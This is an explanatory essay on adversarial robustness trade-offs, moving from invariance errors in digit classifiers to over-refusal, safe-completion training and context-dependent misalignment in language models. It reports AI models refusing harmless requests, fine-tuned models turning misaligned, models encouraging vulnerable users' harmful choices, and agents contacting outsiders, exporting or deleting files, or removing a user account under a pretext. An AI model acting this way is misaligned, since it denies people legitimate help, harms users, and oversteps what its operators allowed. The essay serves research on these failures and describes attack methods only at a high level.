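To test this on real models, Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then blended the test digit towards that one as far as the radius of 0.4 allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the same limit. Forty people labelled both altered and unaltered digits, and at least 70% of them agreed on a new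 label for 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

The certified model gave the automatic images their original labels 96% of the time, so it was as stable as its certificate guaranteed. But it agreed with people on only 60% of them (the paper's detailed results give 63%). On the hand-made images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing at random among ten digits. These figures are close to the shares of images whose original labels people had kept, 63% and 12%. The model made these errors because it was trained to ignore the alterations. When people relabelled an altered image, the certificate for the original is therefore a proof that the model gets the altered version wrong.

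The experiments also included models without certificates. For each model, the table shows how often it keeps the original label under ordinary attacks and how often it matches the human label on the automatically generated images that people relabelled. ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of another defence.

| Model | Resists attacks, radius 0.3 | Agrees with people, radius 0.3 | Resists attacks, radius 0.4 | Agrees with people, radius 0.4 |
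|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| ABS | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained at 0.3 | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |

At both radii, the most resistant model agrees with people least. People relabelled only 21 images at radius 0.3 and 37 at 0.4, so the percentages are rough. The models also differ in design, so Tramèr and colleagues trained one design at radii from 0 to 0.4. A larger training radius again meant more resistance to attacks and less agreement with people.

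The harm from this training extended to larger changes than the benefit did. Training at 0.3 gave little protection at 0.4, but a model trained at only 0.2 did worse than the undefended model on digits altered by 0.3 or more. The argument about radii doesn't imply this, so choosing the radius cautiously doesn't fully solve the problem.

Whether robust training reduced risk here depends on which changes we count. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) divides the allowed set S into changes that preserve the human label and changes that flip it. The certified model's worst-case loss was low over changes that preserve the label, but high over changes that flip it, and higher there than an undefended model's. S was used to represent changes that don't matter to people, but it also contained some that do. An undefended model isn't safe either, since ordinary attacks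 on it almost always succeed. Robust training replaced that weakness with a weakness to changes that flip the label, which the certificate didn't measure.

### Why an ordinary test misses it

The certified model does well on the MNIST test set because the test set contains hardly any images like the altered ones. Its digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. There, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps to identify an 8, and changes of 0.4 hardly affect that number, since they can raise a black pixel only to 0.4. But a faint grey stroke can make people read a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues call a feature like this pixel count "overly robust".

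An artificial task illustrates the idea. The true label is the sign of a quantity that is always +1/2 or −1/2. A second quantity is +1 or −1 and matches the label only about half the time in general, but suppose it matches 95% of the time in a tidied dataset. A model that uses only the second quantity is 95% accurate on that dataset, and no change smaller than 1 can alter its answer. But changing the first quantity by slightly more than 1/2 can reverse the true label while the model's answer stays the same, so an attacker can make the model wrong in every case.

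The artificial task also suggests a remedy, data augmentation, in which the developer adds altered examples whose correct labels are already known. If the second quantity is randomised in training, it no longer predicts the label, so the model has to use the first. Tramèr and colleagues tried augmentation on digits by rotating and shifting the training images before attacking them. The resulting models agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

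### Training against both errors

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues trained a digit classifier on both kinds of altered image (*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, 2023). Ten people labelled 500 images whose meaning might have changed, and the researchers mixed these with ordinary attacks at a radius of 0.3 during training.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attacks | Changed meaning |
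|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary attacks only | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both at once gives a better balance but doesn't remove the trade-off. It averages 75.0% across the last two columns, compared with 73.4% for training on ordinary attacks only, and each column is based on 100 test images. The human labels were essential. When Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard model with labels from the program that made the images, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%.

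Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, propose changing the objective. They argue that the usual definition of robustness pushes a model's output to stay constant around each image, when it should vary as the correct answer varies. *Training Image Derivatives* (2023) similarly argues that both errors would vanish if a model responded to every small change exactly as a true labeller would. However, nobody has a formula for the true labeller.

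Tramèr and colleagues expected the problem to spread beyond digits once stronger defences existed. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports signs of it in CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photos, at the standard attack radius of 8/255. The paper's best model resisted attack on 73.7% of 10,000 images. Three of the researchers and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that fooled it, and the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of these 727, the model and most of the human labellers chose the same class, which differed from the original label. The benchmark counts these answers as errors, although the model may have been responding to a real change in the image.

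If people would label all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90%, which matches the ceiling Bartoldson and colleagues predict for models with unlimited computing power. But the labellers didn't look at images where the attack had failed to change the model's answer. If an attack changed what an image showed but not the model's answer, it would count as a success for the model, so this study couldn't detect invariance errors.

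Robust training seems to reduce a different kind of excessive invariance. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) studies the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Most of these images look like noise to a person. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while the set of real photos of one class has about 10. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, down to about 250.

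This is compatible with the results on digits, because a network can stop classifying noise as a cat and still ignore the strokes that turn a 3 into a 5. Part of the drop may come from the 90% threshold. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about real photos they classify correctly, so the threshold is much harder for them to reach.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robust models also tend to make more mistakes on unaltered images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this is unavoidable in a simple setting where high accuracy depends on combining many weak features. Suppose 10,000 independent features average 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single feature is nearly useless, but the average of all of them has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign identifies the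 class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.06 toward the other class can make the sign wrong 99.9% of the time. A robust model has to ignore these features and give up the accuracy they provide.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) replied that real image datasets don't force a choice between accuracy and robustness. Images of different classes in the standard datasets are much farther apart than the usual perturbation radii, so a classifier could be both accurate and robust on them. But images that fall in the gap between classes can still be meaningful, even if the dataset contains none of them. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an overly robust model can fit its training data only if there is such a gap. The same gap that allows a robust model to be accurate on test data can therefore also hide invariance errors.

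Theoretical results on robustness and accuracy differ because they rest on different assumptions. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved that with two classes and no limit on the classifier's flexibility, robust training draws a boundary close to the best possible one. The gap is at most proportional to √ε, or to ε if the best boundary is smooth. With finite data, however, their proof requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For a much more restricted type of model, *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds that adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy even with infinite data.

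In practice, robust models are still substantially less accurate than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones on four benchmarks. Where an ordinary model with the same architecture was available, the robust models were on average 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. The gap to the best ordinary model of any design averaged 7.7 to 29.5 points, but that gap also reflects differences in architecture and training data.

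The loss of accuracy also grows with the radius. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) reports results for one architecture on ImageNet, a large collection of photos. Accuracy is 76.2% with ordinary training, and 73.2%, 70.4% and 62.8% with robust training at radii of 0.5, 1 and 3 (measured here as the square root of the summed squared changes). At a radius of 1, the robust model misclassified 5,002 images that the ordinary model got right, but correctly classified 2,140 that the ordinary model got wrong. Removing fine detail from those 2,140 images let the ordinary model classify up to 32% of them correctly, which suggests that the detail had caused those errors.

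Larger training runs may reduce the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that image encoders given large-scale adversarial training on pictures and text perform almost as well on these inputs as their non-robust counterpart. But three months earlier, *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) called combining robustness with ordinary accuracy in such models a "critical open problem".

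## Hardening chat models and refusing harmless requests

Developers harden chat models in much the same way as image classifiers, with a similar side effect. The digit classifier that learned to ignore small changes also ignored some that altered the digit. A chat model that learns to refuse harmful requests in any wording may also refuse harmless requests that resemble them, which is called over-refusal. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) contrast a harmless question about how to eliminate jobs at a company with a similarly worded but worrying one about "terminating people I don't like".

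### From pixels to prompts

Hardening a chat model poses the same min-max problem as hardening an image model, with the chance of a harmful answer as the loss. But text can't change in tiny steps as pixel values can, so finding the most damaging version of a request takes many trials. Latent adversarial training (LAT) avoids this search by altering the model's internal activations instead of the words.

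1. Take a harmful request and pair it with a refusal.
2. Nudge the model's internal numbers in the direction that makes the refusal less likely.
3. Train the model to refuse despite the nudge.
4. Train it on ordinary requests with normal answers too, so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that adversarial training covers too few of the requests people might make, so simple rewording can still defeat it. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a second language model to generate a wider range of requests.

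Papers on defences usually report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. In a stricter version, researchers try several attacks on each request and count a failure if any works. With each loss scored 0 or 1, this measure takes the worst loss among the attacks tried on each request, then averages over requests. A better attack might raise the rate, as with images. As with any limit on harm, a model can score zero by refusing everything.

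### Harmless requests that look alarming

To detect over-refusal, researchers use collections of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). XSTest, a common collection, has 250 of these requests. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2026) reports XSTest results alongside the stricter attack score for several defences, including its own, ASD.

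| Model | Defence | Harmful requests on which some attack worked | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 100% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 44% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ASD | 14% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT, then ASD | 1% | 35.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 100% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | LAT | 96% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Circuit breakers | 98% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | DAT | 47% | 42.4% |
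| Llama-3-8B | ASD | 8% | 44.0% |

Every defence that gave substantial protection also reduced compliance with harmless requests by at least 34 percentage points. But the amount of protection gained for a given loss of compliance varied a lot. On Llama, LAT reduced compliance by 27 points, yet at least one attack still succeeded on 96% of harmful requests. ASD protected Llama better than DAT did and reduced compliance less.

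The damage hardly shows up on ordinary benchmarks. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, was 78.9% before ASD and 78.2% after, although the model went from answering every XSTest request for a definition to refusing 92% of them. ASD also includes training on ordinary requests to preserve the model's behaviour. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues removed that part in a one-round test on Llama, compliance on XSTest fell from 75.6% to zero.

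Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, tried to harden a model without showing it any harmful requests. They used latent adversarial training (LAT) on 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care", to teach the model to agree with the good traits and reject the bad ones. On a difficult set of harmless prompts that sound alarming, their model refused 97.3% and a model with ordinary LAT refused 99.6%. Both models refused nearly everything, though the researchers describe the difference as better calibration. They give no figure for the untreated model, so we can't tell how much of the refusal came from the training.

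An ordinary user would not encounter the 99.6% rate. On a plainer set of harmless prompts, Llama 3 scored 0.99 before LAT and 0.92 after. Llama 2 fell from 0.78 to 0.13, which would make it useless for almost any task.

### Defences that add few refusals

The trade-off is common, but some defences largely avoid it. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, studied diffusion language models, which start with a blank answer and fill it in over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Their detector, ReFuse, reads the model's internal state for the prompt and for the still-blank answer, and blocks the request if the combined signal looks harmful. These are the results for LLaDA-8B.

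| Defence | Average attack success | XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 12.2% |
| RPO | 43.5% | 28.3% |
| Self-Reminder | 28.4% | 20.6% |
| Detector reading the prompt only | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| ReFuse | 3.3% | 15.6% |

RPO and Self-Reminder both add text to the user's prompt. They raised refusals by 16.11 and 8.34 percentage points and protected the model less than either detector did. The prompt-only detector added no refusals, and ReFuse added 3.34 points, which is six of the 180 requests tested. With either text-based defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the increase in refusals.

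The attacks in the table were not designed to get past ReFuse. An attacker who could see the detector's score eventually succeeded on 11% of harmful goals. On another model, Dream-7B, Self-Reminder protected almost as well as ReFuse and refused fewer harmless requests, so the ranking depends on the model too.

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that refusal often depends on a single pattern of internal activity, which attacks suppress. They repeatedly found such a pattern, blocked it along with all the earlier ones, and trained the model to refuse without them. On Qwen2.5-14B, average attack success fell from 28.5% to 1.1%, while compliance with XSTest's harmless requests rose from 94% to 96%. Compliance fell from 98% to 92% on Llama 3 and from 72% to 46% on Llama 2.

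Part of the good result probably comes from training on similar questions, since the training data included 200 XSTest prompts and the test used the other 50. Still, when Coalson and Hong increased the weight on helpfulness for a small model, compliance with harmless requests rose from 40.8% to 94.5%, while attack success rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%. Much of the over-refusal at the lower weight therefore added very little safety.

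A defence can also do badly both at blocking unsafe requests and at answering harmless ones. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 defences on six open models. Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, let through the fewest unsafe requests overall, but it could refuse more than half of the harmless XSTest prompts outright. A filter that looks for statistically unusual text refused many safe questions from real users and, on most models, blocked hardly any additional unsafe ones. Self-Paraphrase, which rewords the request first, seldom refused harmless requests, but on five of the six models it let through more unsafe requests than were let through with no defence.

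### Why refusals spread

Lu and colleagues trace over-refusal to the way one training example affects the model's answers to others. If a training step makes the model more likely to refuse prompt x, the change for another prompt x′ is roughly

change in chance of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x)

where K measures how far the two prompts' answers depend on the same adjustable numbers in the same way. They found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded harmful, and that it stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. Refusals of both kinds therefore rose together.

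To fix this, they add a stage before safety training that pushes apart the model's internal representations of harmful prompts and of alarming but harmless ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, compliance with one set of alarming but harmless prompts rose from 34% to 71%, while the share of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 95% to 94%. General quality fell slightly, with an automated judge preferring the new model's answers to the ordinary safety-trained model's in 45.8% of comparisons.

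### A refusal that is only an opening

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on what it has already written. Akhondzadeh and colleagues separate two abilities that the usual score combines: safe entry, which means starting with a refusal, and recovery, which means switching to a refusal after the model has begun to comply.

Suppose two models each open with a refusal 99.9% of the time when given harmful requests. When the opening is compliant instead, the first model always goes on to give a harmful answer, while the second always stops and refuses. A test of 100 answers would reveal this difference only about one time in ten. But if an attacker can raise the chance of a compliant opening to 50%, the first model gives a harmful answer half the time and the second never does.

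Standard adversarial training does not reliably produce the second model. It raises the probability of each word in a prescribed refusal, which directly affects only the model's choices along that sequence. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even though one always recovers from a given compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that the model's choices after different openings can vary independently. In a real network, those choices depend on the same parameters, so training on one sequence can still help on another.

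The experiments suggest that it doesn't help enough. When the researchers supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, the DAT version of Qwen no longer gave direct refusals, but usually produced broken text and sometimes complied. Its refusals also looked memorised, since 99.66% of 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests were the same response.

ASD trains on the answers that the model itself writes under attack. At every token of a harmful answer, it compares the attacked model's next-token probabilities with those of a frozen copy that received the original, unaltered request, and moves the first towards the second. The copy usually prefers to turn back, so the model learns to do so from wherever it has strayed. If D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' possible continuations from some point, their chances of recovering from that point differ by at most

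√(D/2)

With D = 0.02, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. Above D = 2, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. The bound also limits only how much the model differs from the copy, so it doesn't ensure recovery where the copy wouldn't recover. In the test with supplied openings, the ASD model refused more often than the DAT model at every length, although its advantage shrank with longer openings.

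Broken text also distorts scoring, because if only harmful answers are counted, it looks like a success for the defence. *REINS* (2026), a paper on steering a model's internal features, avoids this by sorting responses into harmful, refusal, other safe and collapsed.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

The training methods so far teach a model when to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a different approach, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. The paper starts with a weakness of o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. o3 fully answered a request for technical details about igniting a fireworks compound, but refused a slightly more suspicious-sounding request for the same details, even though the information would be equally dangerous in both cases.

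Safe-completion training first shows the model examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards each response by

reward = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A severe violation has s = 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low h, so it earns little. A refusal with useful alternatives can earn much more.

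Because s falls with severity, the reward separates minor violations from serious ones, which a yes-or-no label can't do. But a less safe answer can also earn more if it is more helpful. A complete answer with a minor violation (h = 1, s = 0.7) earns 0.7, while a fully safe partial answer (h = 0.6, s = 1) earns 0.6. The scale also stops at zero, so a severe violation and a catastrophic one earn the same. And because training maximises the average reward, slightly better answers in most cases can outweigh a severe violation in a few.

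Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The first pair were experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The second pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differ in many other ways. On dual-use prompts, where the same answer could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, safe completion improved safety in the experimental pair, and GPT-5 Thinking was safe 9 percentage points more often than o3. On openly malicious prompts, GPT-5 Thinking's advantage was 10 points, while the two experimental models were about equally safe.

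Safe answers also became more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts in the controlled pair. Part of that gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 and safety advice 2. Ratings by human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy are better evidence. The reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts and rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

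### How often and how badly

Yuan and colleagues also graded how harmful each unsafe answer was. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These percentages are shares of the failures, not of all answers, and such a share can fall without anything getting safer. If a model gives 10 unsafe answers of which 4 are serious, the share is 40%. Add 30 trivial violations and it drops to 10%, with the same 4 serious answers. The rate that matters is

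P(serious) = P(unsafe) × P(serious, given unsafe)

GPT-5's unsafe answers were both less frequent and less severe than o3's, so serious failures became rarer. In the controlled pair, the two models gave unsafe answers to the biology prompts about equally often, so a count of those answers would have shown no benefit, but the safe-completion model's were milder. On malicious prompts about illegal activity, the safe-completion model failed slightly more often, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

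A count of successful attacks can also understate risk. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents that use software tools by severity. With one defence, the attack success rate fell to zero, but in one episode (2% of the total) the agent still reached severity level 4 by another route. One episode is too few to estimate the true rate reliably, but it shows that a yes-or-no score can miss a consequential action.

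Partial answers look less safe in an outside test, *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which tried 20 models on benign, dual-use and malicious versions of 115 tasks. For dual-use requests, an automated grader judged 58% of high-level answers unsafe, about as many as direct answers (52%). When a model first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that concretely, 19% of answers were judged unsafe. Leaving out the procedure often isn't enough, since a general account of weak points can still help someone exploit them. However, the models chose which kind of answer to give, so part of the difference may come from the requests.

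Small changes in wording also affected safety. The models responded safely to all five versions of the same dual-use request only 53% of the time. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness. But when asked separately about the requests it had answered unsafely, it correctly classified many of them as calling for a limited answer or a refusal.

### Who bears the cost

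Over-refusal most affects people whose legitimate work sounds dangerous. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) examines 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, but 34.3% of requests to analyse malware and 43.8% of requests to make a system harder to break into. These figures include evasive or generic answers.

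The models refused more often when a prompt said the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of these prompts, and 13.7% of the same prompts after the researchers removed the claim. Some suspicion is reasonable, because a model can't check the claim and attackers make it too. But an attacker can switch to a model without safety training, while a defender may have to use the one their company has approved. A person who is refused can rephrase the question, but an automated defence agent might leave the system exposed.

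If a model refuses to explain how to stop a Python process, the user loses a few minutes and nobody is less safe. If it refuses to help close a security hole during an attack, the refusal may itself cause harm. Let p be the share of people making a request who intend harm, h the extra harm that an answer enables each of them to do, and b the harm that it enables each of the others to prevent. Refusing reduces expected harm only if

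p × h > (1 − p) × b

For the Python question, b is zero, so even a tiny p × h would make refusal the better choice if only safety counted. Only a separate measure of usefulness can justify answering. For the security hole, suppose one requester in 100 is an attacker, and an answer lets the attacker do 20 times as much harm as it lets each defender prevent. Answering then causes an average of 0.2b of harm per request and prevents 0.99b, so refusing makes people less safe on average. With detailed instructions for a biological weapon, h could be so large that refusal is right even if almost everyone asking is a legitimate researcher. A partial answer can be better than either a full answer or a refusal if it lowers h much more than b.

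## Alignment training whose effect depends on the situation tested

Over-refusal happens when a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one. A prompt's resemblance to bad examples in the training data can also make a model give malicious answers to questions it answers well in a standard test.

The best-studied cases start from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small set of examples) to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations unrelated to code.

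*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models. It appeared late in training, after the models had learned the narrow task, so stopping earlier could avoid it.

### Ten thousand good examples

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether ordinary alignment training can repair such a model.

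1. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code.
2. They fine-tuned it again on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat.
3. They asked each resulting model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers to each.
4. They repeated the questions with an added instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string. The instruction asks for nothing harmful, but it resembles the coding data.

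The experiment used three separate training runs. After training on 10,000 good examples, at most about 0.1% of answers in the standard test were misaligned. With the coding instruction, 0.41% were misaligned, all of them in response to two of the eight questions. GPT-4o without any fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers.

The paper overstates the misalignment on those two questions by calling it "substantial". If the average covers all three runs, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400, or roughly 1.6% of the answers to the two questions. Before any repair, the rates in the original work on GPT-4o were 20% on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that evoked coding. The good examples therefore greatly reduced misalignment on both kinds of prompt, but they reduced it proportionally more on ordinary prompts, so the coding rate went from about three times the ordinary rate to about ten times.

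A test in one context can't establish how safe the model is on average or in its worst context. Write r_c for the rate of misaligned answers in context c, and p_c for the share of use that takes place there. Then

average rate = Σ p_c × r_c

worst-context rate = max r_c

The standard test measures r_c for a single context. The result approximates the average r_c only if most real use resembles the test, and it gives no upper bound on r_c in the worst context.

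Dubiński and colleagues point to a larger gap in a more realistic setting. Researchers at Anthropic took a model that had learned to cheat for reward and gave it RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Its misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### Mixing good data with bad

Developers' training data usually contains a few bad examples among many good ones, so Dubiński and colleagues also tested mixtures. In one, all the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other recipes were safe. They also tested training data in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, which gives the assistant an innocent reason to write it.

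| Training data | Model | Cue in the test | Misaligned without cue | Misaligned with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4o | Python format | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat | GPT-4o | Python format | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat | GPT-4.1 | Python format | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | GPT-4o | Bored on a fishing trip | 0% | 8.7% |
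| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Materials for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

The fish row covers one question, and the other rows are averages over all eight. The teaching result didn't hold for GPT-4o, which gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the same cue.

For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% hardly changed the rate with the coding cue, probably because none of the good chat data looked like the coding data. A model can fit such a mixture by learning to behave badly on code-like prompts and well on everything else. Good examples in the same format as the bad ones might work better, although the recipe results show that this isn't enough if they still differ in topic.

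### Moving bad behaviour to another context

Another remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it seem acceptable, so that learning the behaviour is less likely to make the model bad in general. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Anthropic has used the technique to train its Claude models, and its researchers reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%.

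Dubiński and colleagues tried it on a dataset with 90 personal questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, plus about 3,000 ordinary examples. They added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every example. They then asked the trained models for their name in the same distinctive format and counted how often they answered "Hitler".

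| Instruction in the test | Trained without inoculation | Trained with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | At most 1% in seven of ten models |
| The inoculation prompt | 0% | Nearly 100% |

Inoculation prompting removed most of the behaviour from one context but created it in another, where models trained without it never showed the behaviour. Whether users are better off depends on how often they write something close to the inoculation prompt.

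That is hard to predict, because some instructions with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought out the persona. Inoculation did not create every trigger, though. "When roleplaying, be funny!" produced the persona in some inoculated models, but it also did so 69% of the time in models without inoculation.

The side effect is smaller when training more closely resembles Anthropic's. In a separate experiment, researchers used an inoculation prompt while training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. They then tested it on the eight open questions with the same prompt. 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, training on answers that included written-out reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

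### Safety training before reinforcement learning

Misaligned behaviour can also develop after safety training, if later reinforcement learning rewards it. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small chat models to please simulated users, using another language model's prediction of each user's satisfaction as the reward. Half the users wanted approval for something unwise, such as taking up smoking to stay thin. The researchers measured how much more a model encouraged these users than it encouraged more cautious ones.

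They used three settings and compared each model's size with its largest gap. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that larger models always had larger gaps, and −1 that they always had smaller ones.

| Setting | Correlation between size and harmful gap |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| General advice chatbot | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

The reversal across environments is between larger and smaller models, all of which had received safety training, although the paper's full title describes it as a change in the direction of safety training's effect. Eshuijs and colleagues compared models with and without safety training only in the therapy setting. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it learned to encourage harm about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size showed little or none. Safety training therefore protected against this in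 the one setting where they tested its effect, and the experiment doesn't show that it made anything worse in the other two.

The protection probably comes from the training method, which reinforces only answers that the model itself writes. If safety training makes harmful encouragement rare, there is little of it to reinforce. Still, a model's behaviour before this reinforcement is a poor guide to its behaviour afterwards. In the therapy setting, Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero, but the 4-billion-parameter model ended with a larger gap than the two smallest models in the family.

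To explain the reversal, the researchers changed the general advice setting step by step until it resembled the therapy one. Telling the chatbot it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and harm. Size became nearly as protective as in the therapy setting only after they also stated the user's vulnerability outright and removed differences in writing style between the two kinds of user. Larger models seem better at heeding explicit warnings, but also better at inferring from a user's tone what that user wants to hear.

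### Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders

Safety training can also reduce some kinds of harm while increasing others. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) asked AI agents to summarise a company's confidential documents in an internal log. In 64 scenarios the documents revealed wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicine. The agents could also send email, export documents, and alter or delete files.

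The researchers compared four safety-trained models with uncensored versions of the same models. These are the results for the wrongdoing scenarios, with 320 runs per model. A run counts as misaligned if the agent contacts an outsider or takes any other forbidden action.

| Model | Outside contact, safety-trained | Outside contact, uncensored | Any misaligned act, safety-trained | Any misaligned act, uncensored |
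|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 27.5% | 0.3% | 84.1% | 65.3% |
| Gemma-12B | 43.4% | 6.9% | 57.8% | 30.9% |
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 18.4% | 61.6% | 86.3% |
| Qwen-Coder-32B | 7.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% | 64.1% |

The uncensored Mistral contacted an outsider in one run, and the safety-trained version did so in 88. On Llama and Qwen, the overall rate was higher without safety training. Outside contact changed too little to explain the increase, so other acts, such as exporting or altering documents, must have become more common. On Mistral and Gemma, the overall rate was lower without safety training, but outside contact fell by more than the overall rate did, so we can't tell from these figures whether the other acts became rarer.

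The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the uncensored models had also been through it before other developers removed their refusals. The Mistral and Llama versions belong to the Dolphin series, whose developers fine-tune models on their own data, so they may differ in more than their willingness to refuse.

People will also disagree about whether outside contact is a harm, since a company would call it a leak but a patient who had received expired medicine might be grateful. Contacting outsiders is harder to defend when nothing is wrong. Judging from the averages over all scenarios, the safety-trained Gemma contacted them in about 9% of runs where the documents showed no wrongdoing. Safety training doesn't have to produce this behaviour. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model trained to put the deploying company's instructions first, contacted outsiders in 0.3% of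 all runs.

### Less safe than the base model

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) makes the stronger claim that safety training can leave an agent less safe than the model it started from. In its example, an agent is asked to demonstrate account deletion "as part of QA testing" by removing a particular user. The original model refuses, but a version trained to resist prompt injection (instructions that attackers hide in material the agent reads) deletes the account.

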